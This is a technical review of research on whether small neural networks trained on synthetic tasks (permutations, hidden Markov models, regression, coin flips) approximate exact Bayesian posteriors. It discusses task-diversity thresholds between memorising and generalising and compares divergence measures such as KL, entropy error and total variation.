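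A general inference procedure could adjust its predictions to a different prior. Suppose that A mapped to A in half of all permutations. Before any pair had appeared, the correct prediction for input A would be A with probability 1/2, but the rule of spreading probability evenly would still give it 1/20. A match under the uniform prior is no evidence that the network could make this adjustment. Agarwal and colleagues partly accept this limit by restricting their claim to filtering and elimination, where a predictor can update the posterior one observation at a time, and excluding "general Bayesian model selection".

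A larger set of permutations would not remove the objection. Any researcher who can calculate the correct predictions has a program that does so, and a network might learn an equivalent program.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a similar argument about the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. If conversations have a maximum length, a finite lookup table could pass by storing a reply to every possible partial conversation. The table would have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which is a good reason to dismiss it, but not a reason to dismiss a compact program. A compact program that passed the Turing test would be remarkable, but the program for permutations is only one line long.

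### A better measure of difficulty

The number of hypotheses is thus a poor guide to how demanding a task is. A coin has infinitely many possible biases, yet after 20 flips the exact predictor needs only the number of heads, a sufficient statistic with 21 possible values. A better measure would account for how much information a predictor must keep from the context, and how much computation it takes to extract that information and turn it into a prediction.

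*Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* defines the statistical complexity of a process as the information content of the smallest summary of its past that is sufficient for predicting its future. *Computational Mechanics* proves that every other sufficient summary determines this smallest one, so no exact predictor can store less information.

The same idea applies to a single prediction. Under a uniform prior, the count of heads after 20 flips contains 4.4 bits of information. For a permutation task with new inputs, the set of outputs already used contains at most 17.5 bits, compared with 61 bits for the permutation itself.

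Agarwal and colleagues put the number of possible hidden Markov models above 10⁴⁰, even on a coarse grid. But the header of each sequence contains the model's tables, so this number has little to do with how hard the task is. The network only has to keep a probability for each of the five hidden states. These probabilities can take any value, so a researcher would have to choose a precision before counting the bits needed to store them.

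A task that needs little information can still be hard. Dalal and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 17, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 16. In half the sequences, the output was ax + b for an input x, with a between 1 and 16 and b between 0 and 16. The other half used arbitrary permutations of the 17 numbers.

There are only 272 rules of the form ax + b. A complete table of them would take about 19,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what a network with 2.8 million parameters can store. Two pairs are enough to identify the rule, if there is one, and specifying it takes only about 8 bits. Networks of this size still failed to learn to recognise these rules. Their entropy error, the average gap between the entropy of their predictions and the correct entropy, was 1.11 bits, and a network with 25 million parameters did no better. Yet a network with the same number of layers and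 the same width as the 2.8-million-parameter networks learned elimination over 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations.

Dalal and colleagues attribute the failure on ax + b to the computation, because finding a requires division modulo 17. Networks of the same design did learn to recognise rules of the form x + b, which requires only subtraction. However, the team did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning x + b, so better training might still succeed on ax + b.

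Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, divide Bayesian prediction into sufficient statistics and a map from those statistics to a forecast. Two-layer transformers closely matched the exact predictor on coin flips with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, even though there are infinitely many possible biases.

A harder task also had infinitely many possible sources. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own Markov chain. The code that matched symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so a predictor had to work it out from all the transitions together. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's log loss was 0.038 bits higher than that of an observer who knew the code and the chains. The difference was about 0.14 bits for two-layer transformers and 0.040 bits for eight-layer transformers. The eight-layer networks also trained on four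 times as many sequences, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra layers.

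## What do networks do when the set of training tasks is small enough to memorise?

Researchers study what a network does when it could memorise its training tasks by limiting the number of tasks. They draw M tasks from the prior once, and call M the task diversity. Each training sequence comes from one of these M tasks, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise. After training, they test the network on new sequences from the M training tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same prior.

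### Two priors for one experiment

The memorising predictor, whose prior is uniform over the M training tasks, is optimal on test sequences from those tasks. The generalising predictor, whose prior is the full distribution that the training tasks were drawn from, is optimal on sequences from new tasks.

In linear regression with training tasks w₁, …, w_M, the memorising predictor estimates the hidden weights as

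ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here pᵢ is the posterior probability of training task i, and the sum inside the exponential runs over the examples seen so far. The estimate is a weighted average of M stored vectors. The generalising predictor's estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**

This formula, known as ridge regression, is another way of writing the posterior mean μ of the regression task described earlier. Both predictors multiply ŵ by the new input x to predict the output, but the ridge formula does not contain the training tasks.

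Suppose the model has one weight, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only training tasks are w = 0.5 and w = −1. After the example x = 1, y = 1, the first task is about 1,800 times as likely as the second, so the memorising estimate is 0.499. The ridge estimate is 0.8, as calculated earlier. If the true weight is 1, further examples move the ridge estimate towards 1, while the memorising estimate stays at 0.5, the nearest stored value. If the true weight is 0.5, the memorising estimate is almost exactly right after one example, and ridge regression needs many more examples to get as close.

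Both predictors apply Bayes' rule exactly and differ only in their prior. The experiment can therefore show which of the two priors describes a network better, but not whether the network is doing inference at all. Even a memorising predictor for regression has to infer from the context which task it faces, because it stores tasks rather than answers.

In the classification task from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the memorising predictor does not use the other examples. Each training item has a fixed label, so the predictor can match a noisy query to a stored item and output that item's label.

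### The task-diversity threshold

Earlier regression experiments had used a new weight vector for every sequence. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a limited set of vectors and varied its size up to 2²⁰, about a million. Each vector had eight weights, each sequence had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Their main network was an eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million sequences.

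With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error matched the memorising predictor's, so the network was optimal on the training tasks but poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it increasingly outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks, and with tens of thousands it came close to ridge regression on both training and new tasks.

This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by adding training data without adding tasks. With 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384) or fewer, the extra data moved the network closer to the memorising predictor. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though each task had already appeared in up to about 4,000 sequences. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps. A smaller network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, which did not change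 when they trained it four times as long.

A network with a blurred memory of its training tasks might also do fairly well on new ones. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a Gaussian centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still had a lower error. They also drew the regression weights from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, and networks above the threshold approached the optimal predictor for that prior. So the networks had learned the shape of the task distribution from a finite sample.

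The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for regressions with 8, 16 and 32 weights. Weight decay, which penalises large network weights during training, lowered the threshold. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised it for the small network.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian with respect to a prior over the M training tasks. The Bayesian predictor for those tasks would minimise the training loss, but above the threshold the network does not. Since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a Gaussian prior, the result is evidence that the network uses a different prior, not that it departs from Bayes' rule. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly write that the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

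### Generalising first, memorising later

A network can also change from one predictor to the other during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this in two-layer transformers, following up an observation by Panwar and colleagues. Their regressions again had eight weights and 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.125. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the transformers showed transient generalisation, in which the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor.

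Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. The change came at a few hundred tasks, compared with more than 16,000 for the main network of Raventós and colleagues. The two teams used different networks, noise levels and criteria, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But they show that the threshold depends on the network and training procedure and is not a fixed property of eight-weight regression.

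Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in urn, regression and classification tasks. In the urn task, the training time at which a network was equally far from both predictors grew faster than linearly with M, the number of training tasks. Raventós and colleagues had measured an earlier point, when the network came closest to ridge regression, and found that the time to reach it grew only as about the square root of M. The two results are compatible if networks trained on more tasks also take longer to move away after that closest point.

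It is less clear whether networks above the threshold would eventually memorise too. Wurgaft and colleagues say their evidence refutes the claim that such networks only move closer to ridge regression. In their regressions with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor during 100,000 training steps, but approached the memorising predictor faster. The *relative* distance therefore shifted towards memorising, while the absolute distance to ridge regression was still shrinking, as Raventós and colleagues had reported. It is an extrapolation to say that these networks would later move away from ridge regression.

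### Why training can stop short of the lowest loss

When M is finite, the memorising predictor has the lowest expected training loss, by the log-loss argument given earlier. A network that converges to ridge regression therefore has a higher expected training loss, and the difference is not necessarily small.

In the regressions of Raventós and colleagues, a generalising predictor that outputs full probabilities has a total log loss over 16 examples about 22 bits higher than that of an observer who knows the weights. For the memorising predictor the excess is at most log₂ M bits, because it starts by giving the true task probability 1/M. With 32,768 tasks that is 15 bits, so memorising saves at least 7 bits per sequence. (The networks minimised squared error, for which the saving has a different size but the same sign.)

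Networks generalise anyway partly because the general rule takes less data to learn. Every training sequence helps to fit the ridge rule, but only one in M carries information about a particular stored vector. Cagnetta and Christensen turn this into a quantitative theory for the urn task, with D topics in place of M tasks, K words, and N documents of T words each. Their argument for an ideal learner is as follows.

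1. Training supplies about N/D documents on each topic, or NT/D words.
2. Estimating K word probabilities from m words costs an extra (K − 1)/2m nats per prediction, as in the urn task.
3. Substituting m = NT/D gives an excess loss of D(K − 1)/2NT over a predictor that knows the topics.

With a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, the excess after N documents is 62/N nats per word, or about 0.006 nats after 10,000 documents. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed for the same excess. The add-one rule is a simple linear function of the word counts. The data needed to learn it depend on the vocabulary and the document length but not on the number of topics, so with enough topics the network learns this general rule first.

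These predictions matched the behaviour of one-layer transformers without any fitted parameters. In the 512-topic example, the loss on new topics fell towards that of the add-one rule, then rose as the network specialised. With a vocabulary of 64 words, networks trained on 32 topics matched the memorising predictor, and those trained on 8,192 matched the add-one rule. The theory implies that a sufficiently flexible and well-trained network always specialises eventually, so the threshold depends on how much data the network receives.

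Another explanation appeals to simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues treat a network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, and model the log odds of the memorising one after N training steps as

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. ΔK is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and raising the compressed sizes to a power β. At first the complexity term is larger, so the mixture is mostly the generalising predictor. As training continues, the loss term grows and eventually outweighs the complexity term. A larger M delays this because it adds vectors to store and shrinks the advantage in loss.

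They fitted α, β and γ to networks' predictions across 11 training runs at a time. In regression, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in those predictions. This fit is impressive for three parameters, but it covers only sequences from training tasks. In some classification experiments, they also had to adjust the complexity measure, multiplying the generalising predictor's code size by five to get a good fit.

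Carroll and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from Bayesian statistics over network weights. For n training samples, the theory favours the solution with the smaller value of

n × loss + λ log n

where λ measures how many parameters a solution effectively uses. Suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 20. It becomes the better choice after about 20,000 samples. If the advantage is only 0.001, the switch comes after about 250,000.

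Measurements by Carroll and colleagues partly support this account. The estimated λ of memorising networks rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the M where transient generalisation began. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly levelled off, perhaps because those networks memorised incompletely. Like the topic theory, this account implies that networks should always end up memorising, but their networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open, suggesting limited capacity or insufficient training.

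Lack of storage is unlikely to be the reason in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. The layers of their main network had roughly 1.6 million parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, those layers could store about 22 bits for each of the eight weights in each of 32,768 tasks. But the memorising predictor must also compare the context with all these weight vectors in a single pass through the network, which may be harder than storing them.

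### A sharp transition in a simpler model

The experiment has an exact mathematical solution if the network is simplified enough. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) analysed regression with a single layer of linear attention. Attention lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input, and the linear version omits a normalising step. The researchers let the number of weights d, the number of tasks M and the number of examples per sequence ℓ grow in proportion, and the number of training sequences n grow as d².

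They measured the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. When contexts are long and training sequences plentiful, this gap is

(1 − M/d) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for M < d, and 0 for M > d

where ρ is the noise variance and c = n/(dℓ). The transition thus comes when there are as many tasks as weights. With little noise the gap is about 1 − M/d, which is the share of directions in weight space that the training tasks leave uncovered. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the result. The memorising predictor behaves very differently, since its gap closes only when M is exponentially large in d.

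A two-block transformer with ordinary attention showed a similar transition, slightly below M = d. Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold that grew in proportion to the number of weights, but it was about 2,000 tasks per weight instead of one. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that linear attention cannot represent the memorising predictor exactly, so it cannot show the later switch from generalising to memorising. This limitation may explain part of the difference. The formula gives the task diversity at which a simple model learns the general rule, not the level at which a flexible network stops memorising.

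Extensions of the theory show that the result depends on the test tasks and the architecture. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) allows the test tasks to come from a different distribution than the training tasks. If the two distributions align poorly, more training tasks can increase the error. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) replaces the linear functions with nonlinear ones. A network with fixed nonlinear features before attention could reach a lower error on the training tasks when there were few tasks and ample data, but a network that learned the nonlinearity after attention typically needed fewer sequences.

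### Different circuits for different priors

Two studies from 2026 examined the internals of networks to test whether the two predictors correspond to different computations. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains with ten symbols and compared the networks with four predictors. Two of these generalise, one from the frequencies of single symbols and one from the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. The other two use the same statistics to identify which training chain produced the sequence, then predict from that chain's stored transition table.

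All the networks began by predicting from single-symbol frequencies, as if the symbols were drawn from an urn. Networks trained on few chains then memorised them, using single symbols at first and gradually pairs. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to generalising from pairs, which is optimal for new chains. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised from pairs for a while and then memorised.

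Gibson and colleagues cut connections one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed, to find which parts of the network produced each behaviour. Generalising from pairs relied on an induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. Memorising from pairs used a circuit that builds a summary of the whole sequence and uses it to retrieve the stored transition probabilities. However, a simplified model of the memorising circuit could also generalise under some conditions, so the circuit's form alone does not determine the prior.

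The team also found evidence for two thresholds in the number of training chains, M. Below the first, memorising develops before the induction head can form. Between the two, the network generalises and later memorises. The generalising period lengthens roughly as 1/(M₂ − M)² as M approaches the second threshold, M₂. If this formula holds, the period becomes infinite at M₂, and a network trained on more chains never memorises. They attribute this limit to a bottleneck in encoding and retrieving the chains. Such a limit would explain a permanent threshold of the kind Raventós and colleagues describe, but the evidence for it is extrapolated from finite training runs.

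A single network can use different predictors for different inputs. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on dice, regression and Markov chain tasks. For each training task they computed a task vector, which is the network's average internal state on long sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks. On sequences from training tasks, the internal state was close to a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that approximated the posterior probabilities of the tasks. On new tasks, the same network represented statistics of the context in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. Those directions appeared only when the training tasks were diverse enough.

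A Bayesian predictor would behave in much the same way if it had a mixed prior, with some probability on the M stored tasks and the rest on the full distribution. A context that fits a stored task well would shift the prediction towards that task, and one that fits none would shift it towards the general rule. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, the mixing weight depends on M and the length of training but not on the context. A network can therefore match ridge regression well on new tasks and still store its training tasks, and only a test on both kinds of task can detect this.

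### Choosing M, training length and checkpoint

The safest way to test whether a network matches the posterior under the full prior is to draw a new task from that prior for every training sequence. Memorising a task then doesn't help the network, and the training loss and the reference posterior are based on the same prior.

If the tasks repeat, researchers should compare the network with both predictors. A network with 50 training tasks can be a nearly perfect Bayesian predictor and still score badly against ridge regression. The changeover for eight-weight regression came at a few hundred tasks in one set of experiments and above 16,000 in another, so no value of M is safe in general. Testing a series of values shows which side of the changeover a particular network is on.

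The difference between the two predictors also depends on the position in the sequence. On training tasks, they differ most while there are fewer examples than weights, and then both converge on the true task. An average over long sequences from training tasks can therefore hide which prior fits the network. On new tasks, the difference persists in long contexts because the memorising predictor can use only its stored vectors.

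With a limited set of tasks, a result holds only for the amount of training used. A network that matches ridge regression after 50,000 steps may match the memorising predictor after 500,000. When the number of tasks is below the threshold, training longer to improve a poor match makes predictions on new tasks worse.

Researchers usually keep the checkpoint (the saved copy of the network) with the lowest validation loss. This has a similar effect if the validation sequences come from the training tasks, because it favours copies that have specialised. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest error on new tasks has the opposite bias, because it selects the copy closest to the generalising predictor. Researchers can avoid both biases by fixing the checkpoint in advance or by reporting the network's distance to each predictor throughout training.

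## How should a network's predictions be compared with the posterior?

The studies described so far measure a network's distance from the posterior differently. Mikulik and colleagues used KL divergence, Raventós and colleagues used squared error, and Agarwal and colleagues mainly used entropy error. The choice matters because predictions that are badly wrong can score perfectly on some measures.

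### Five measures

At a given context, let p be the posterior predictive distribution, q the network's prediction, and H(p) = −Σ p log p the entropy of p. The common measures are:

- Entropy error, |H(q) − H(p)|.
- KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the network, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).
- KL divergence in the reverse direction, KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p).
- Total variation distance, ½ Σ |p − q|, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event.
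- Excess log loss, which is the network's log loss minus that of the posterior predictive on the same outcomes.

If two input-output pairs from a permutation of the symbols A to D have outputs A and B, the posterior predictive for a new input gives C and D a probability of 1/2 each. The table lists the entropy error and KL divergence, in bits, for five possible predictions.

| Network's prediction | Entropy error | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Total variation |
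|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 on A, 1/2 on B | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| 1/4 on every symbol | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 1 on C | 1 | infinite | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 on C, 1/4 on D | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 on A, 0.495 on C, 0.495 on D | 0.07 | 0.014 | infinite | 0.01 |

If p is the exact posterior and q is the network's prediction, KL(p‖q) is infinite when the network gives zero probability to a possible outcome, and KL(q‖p) is infinite when it gives any nonzero probability to an impossible one. Total variation is always finite, but it treats a drop from 0.01 to 0 the same as a drop from 0.50 to 0.49, even though only the first rules out a possible outcome.

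Aswadi and colleagues combine the two directions in a symmetrised KL divergence for their urns and Markov chains, where the posterior predictive contains no zeros under the full prior. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) compares language models with an exact posterior over short computer programs. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, (p + q)/2. This divergence never exceeds one bit, even when p or q contains zeros.

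Squared error, the usual measure for regression, compares only the means of the two predictions. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and a single observation, in which two different priors lead to the same posterior mean. For one new input, the two predictive distributions also have the same mean, so comparing means would not distinguish them, even though one has a single peak and the other has two.

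### Excess log loss is an average KL divergence

If the test sequences come from the same prior and likelihood as the reference posterior, the log-loss argument given earlier implies that the network's expected log loss at each context exceeds that of the posterior predictive by KL(p‖q). Averaged over contexts, this excess is the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the network. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), has no such connection to the loss. Summing the expected excess losses over a whole sequence gives the KL divergence between the true distribution over sequences and the network's, which Aswadi and colleagues take as the training objective.

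The identity fails when the test tasks do not follow the prior. If every test coin has a bias of 3/4, a rule that always gives heads a probability of 3/4 will beat the posterior predictive for a uniform prior. Its excess log loss is then negative, which KL(p‖q) can never be. Feder and Urbanke point out that this can happen in their tests with fixed parameters. A clearly negative value is therefore a sign of a mistake only when the test tasks are drawn from the prior.

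Because p is known, a researcher can compute KL(p‖q) exactly at each sampled context. A researcher can also estimate it by averaging the difference in log loss over outcomes, but this adds noise. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the share-of-heads rule has an expected excess log loss of 0.025 bits, but a single further flip gives a difference of either −0.17 or 0.42 bits. Testing the two predictors on separate flips would require about ten times as many flips for the same precision. Feder and Urbanke avoid this by running both predictors on the same test sequences and taking the difference within each sequence before averaging.

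### The error that no network can remove

As in the urn task, part of a network's total error comes from uncertainty that training cannot reduce. After the same four flips, the share-of-heads rule loses 0.134 bits compared with an observer who knows the coin's bias. Of that loss, 0.109 bits come from not knowing the bias, and the remaining 0.025 bits come from the rule's departure from the posterior predictive.

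Wakayama and Suzuki, in work first released in October 2025, use the corresponding split for squared error. Let m be the posterior mean and a the network's answer. Then

E(θ − a)² = (a − m)² + E(θ − m)²

where the expectation is over the posterior. The cross term vanishes because θ − m averages to zero. For the share-of-heads rule, the Bayes gap (a − m)² is 0.007 and the posterior variance is 0.032. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) proves the log-loss version for networks trained by the method of Müller and colleagues.

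Better training shrinks the Bayes gap, but only more examples in the context reduce the other part of the error, the average posterior variance. When a network's error falls within a sequence, most of the fall may come from the lower posterior variance, so it is weak evidence that the network is close to the posterior. Wakayama and Suzuki measured the Bayes gap separately on 1,000 test prompts that mixed linear and nonlinear regressions. The gap generally shrank as they increased either the number of training prompts or their length.

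### What entropy error misses

The entropy of a prediction depends on its probabilities but not on which symbols they belong to. The first prediction in the table therefore has an entropy error of zero, even though it puts all its probability on A and B, the two outputs that cannot occur.

This weakness is worse in the permutation task with 20 symbols, because the correct entropy for a new input at the kth query is log₂(21 − k) bits, whatever pairs the network has seen. A network could ignore the pairs, spread its probability evenly over the first 21 − k letters of the alphabet, and have zero entropy error at every query. At the nineteenth query it would always give A and B a probability of 1/2 each, so it would give the true output a probability of zero nine times out of ten.

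An early version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues stated that a model performs correct Bayesian inference "if and only if" its predictive entropy tracks the correct entropy at every position. The "only if" is right because equal distributions have equal entropies, but the alphabetical predictor is a counterexample to the "if". The current version calls entropy matching "necessary but not sufficient" and adds KL and total variation figures, although it also calls entropy a "diagnostic sufficient statistic".

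In the hidden Markov task, the correct entropy varies from sequence to sequence, so a network cannot match it from the position alone. But a network could match the entropy and still predict the wrong probabilities, because swapping the probabilities of two symbols leaves the entropy unchanged.

Entropy error is informative when other evidence limits how the network can be wrong. Suppose that a network spreads its probability evenly over m unused outputs when the posterior predictive favours one of them. Then

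KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p × m) = log m − H(p)

which is exactly the entropy error. The failed arithmetic experiments of Dalal and colleagues show this pattern. For rules of the form ax + b, the entropy error of 1.11 bits is 0.77 nats, and the KL divergence is 0.76 nats. The two measures agree about as closely for polynomials of degree two to five. This is what one would expect if the networks had learned to eliminate used outputs and nothing more. The entropy error alone could not have shown that.

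### What calibration misses

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The posterior predictive is calibrated when tasks come from the prior, but so are many worse predictors.

For the coin with a uniform prior, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all flips across all coins are heads, whether at the first flip or the hundredth. But it ignores the evidence from earlier flips, which the posterior predictive uses. Its expected log loss is therefore 0.173 bits higher than the posterior predictive's after four flips, and the difference approaches 0.279 bits as the number of flips grows.

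Calibration and entropy error can each miss errors that the other detects. The alphabetical predictor has the correct entropy but is badly calibrated, since at the nineteenth query it gives A a probability of 1/2 although A comes up one time in 20. The constant coin predictor is calibrated but has too much entropy on average.

Together, the two checks are much stronger. Suppose that a predictor's whole distribution is calibrated, so that whenever it predicts q, the outcomes do follow q. Its expected log loss then equals its own average entropy. Subtracting the expected loss of the posterior predictive gives

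average KL(p‖q) = average H(q) − average H(p)

If a fully calibrated predictor has the same average entropy as the posterior predictive, the two must therefore be identical. After four coin flips, the constant predictor has an average entropy of 1 bit and the posterior predictive has 0.827 bits. The difference is again the excess of 0.173 bits. In practice, computing KL(p‖q) directly is easier than checking the calibration of a whole distribution over 20 symbols.

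The word "calibration" causes confusion in this literature. Agarwal and colleagues use "entropy calibration error" for the difference in entropy, and Dalal and colleagues use "calibration gap" for a distance from the exact posterior. Ozelim and Zenil avoid the term because in machine learning it usually means agreement between confidence and accuracy.

### Checking a published table

The current version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper includes a table meant to verify that whole distributions match, not just their entropies. It reports KL(q‖p), which they write as KL(model‖Bayes), and total variation, each averaged over 2,000 held-out sequences. The table has two problems.

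One issue is the direction of the divergence. The networks produce probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates each symbol's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Every symbol therefore gets a positive probability, unless the computer rounds a tiny value to zero. In the permutation task, the posterior gives used outputs a probability of exactly zero, so KL(q‖p) should be infinite from the second query onwards. Yet the values in the table are 0.00082 nats for new inputs and less than 0.000001 for repeated ones.

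Agarwal and colleagues may have computed KL(p‖q) instead, left out the impossible outputs (those already used), or replaced the zeros with a small constant, but they do not mention any of these steps in the paper. The steps would give different results. Suppose a network gives one used output a probability of 0.0001 and is otherwise correct. KL(p‖q) is then 0.0001 nats. Replacing each zero in the posterior with 10⁻⁶ makes KL(q‖p) about 0.0004 nats, and replacing it with 10⁻¹² makes it about 0.0017. Leaving out the used outputs would hide the mistake that the task is supposed to detect.

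The other problem is that the KL and total variation figures do not fit together. Pinsker's inequality states that, with KL divergence in nats,

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

This limit holds for either direction of the divergence. It also holds for averages, because the average of a square root is never greater than the square root of the average. The table below compares the published figures with the limit.

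| Task | Reported KL (nats) | Largest total variation allowed | Reported total variation | Half the reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, new inputs | 0.00082 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.0135 |
| Hidden Markov models | 0.00011 | 0.0074 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

Both reported distances exceed the limit. Omitting the factor of ½ from the definition of total variation would double every value. That could explain the permutation figure, which falls below the limit when halved. The hidden Markov figure is still too high when halved, and rounding is too small to account for the difference. Zero probabilities cannot explain it either, because the emission probabilities in that task are all positive. The two hidden Markov figures therefore cannot both be correct averages over the same predictions. The paper reports results for two transformers of nearly equal size on this task, so it may have mixed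 up the two networks.

The finding of a close match still holds despite these problems. A total variation of 0.027 means that the probability of any event is off by at most 2.7 percentage points on average. However, the table cannot confirm the match to the precision its figures suggest. Agarwal and colleagues also overstate their precision when they describe an entropy error of 0.003 bits as smaller than single-precision rounding noise. Rounding an entropy of about 4 bits to single precision changes it by well under a millionth of a bit.

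### What a report should contain

A report should give KL(p‖q), where p is the exact posterior and q is the network's prediction, because it equals the expected excess log loss. The report should also state the units and how it treats zero probabilities. Total variation is also useful because it is easy to interpret. Signed entropy error can show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but it should not be the main score.

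An average over positions can hide a large error at one of them. With 19 queries, an average entropy error of 0.003 bits could come from perfect predictions at 18 queries and an error of 0.057 bits at the last. An error of that size occurs when the network predicts 64% and 36% instead of 50% and 50%. Agarwal and colleagues, Dalal and colleagues, and Feder and Urbanke report some errors by position. Researchers should also give the worst error across test contexts, since an average over thousands of sequences can hide a few confident mistakes. They should take the absolute entropy difference at each context before averaging, or overconfident and underconfident predictions will cancel out.

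The comparison should use more than one training run, because a standard error across test sequences shows how precisely a researcher has measured one network, but not how much networks trained from different random seeds differ. In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, two runs of a four-layer transformer had gaps of 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits after four symbols. Dalal and colleagues report the spread over three seeds for most of their main results.

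Scores should also come from positions where the posterior is still spread out. In the program task of Ozelim and Zenil, the examples leave only one candidate answer in 63% of the cases scored, and in 93% of those scored after the final example. Every predictor has a divergence of zero in these cases, so including them makes all predictors look better. Repeated inputs in the permutation task test only lookup, so researchers should not average the score on them with the score on new inputs.

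A small error means little unless it is compared with the errors of simple predictors. In the permutation task with new inputs, a predictor that always gives every output a probability of 1/20 has an average error of 1.11 bits. A predictor that rules out all but one of the used outputs has an average error of 0.175 bits. For both predictors, KL(p‖q) and entropy error are the same. An entropy error of 0.003 bits is about what a network would get if it overlooked one used output in one of every 58 sequences and was otherwise perfect.

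Calculating the error that a rival explanation predicts can also reveal inconsistencies in reported results. Agarwal and colleagues report an entropy error of 1.85 bits for a network without attention and conclude that it learned only the overall frequencies of the outputs. Such a network would have an error of 1.11 bits on new inputs. The reported error could be higher because many of the test inputs were repeats, for which the correct entropy is zero.

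The most useful baseline is a good predictor that lacks the ability under test. For their hidden-code task, Feder and Urbanke included a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 symbols as an ordinary Markov chain and ignores the pairs. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was 0.124 bits above that of an observer who knew the code and the chains. The two-layer transformers, at about 0.14 bits above the observer, did no better than this predictor, which does not infer the code. The eight-layer transformers, at 0.040 bits, clearly beat it.

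## How closely do small trained networks match the exact posterior?

Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks on four tasks with exact answers: permutations of 20 symbols, hidden Markov models with five states, linear regression with three weights, and associative recall. Their networks had roughly 0.6 to 5 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. They compared four designs, which differ in how information from earlier in the sequence reaches a prediction:

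- A transformer uses attention to compare the current position with earlier ones and copy information from those that match.
- Mamba reads the sequence once and keeps a memory of fixed size. The current symbol controls how much of the memory it keeps and what it adds.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older recurrent design that also has a fixed-size memory. Its gates depend on the current symbol and the network's previous state.
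- A feedforward network passes its input through a stack of layers and has neither attention nor a memory.

The training objective was log loss. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stayed at 0.001 for permutations. For hidden Markov models, it rose to 0.0003 over the first 1,000 steps and then decayed.

### The main scores

On 2,000 held-out permutations, the transformer had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits. Its error on hidden Markov models was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 observations.

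Surprisingly, the error is 40 times smaller on the harder task. The learning rate may be one reason, since a constant rate keeps the weights fluctuating until the end of training, while a decaying rate lets them settle. Permutations also require a probability of exactly zero for outputs that have already been used, which a softmax can only approach.

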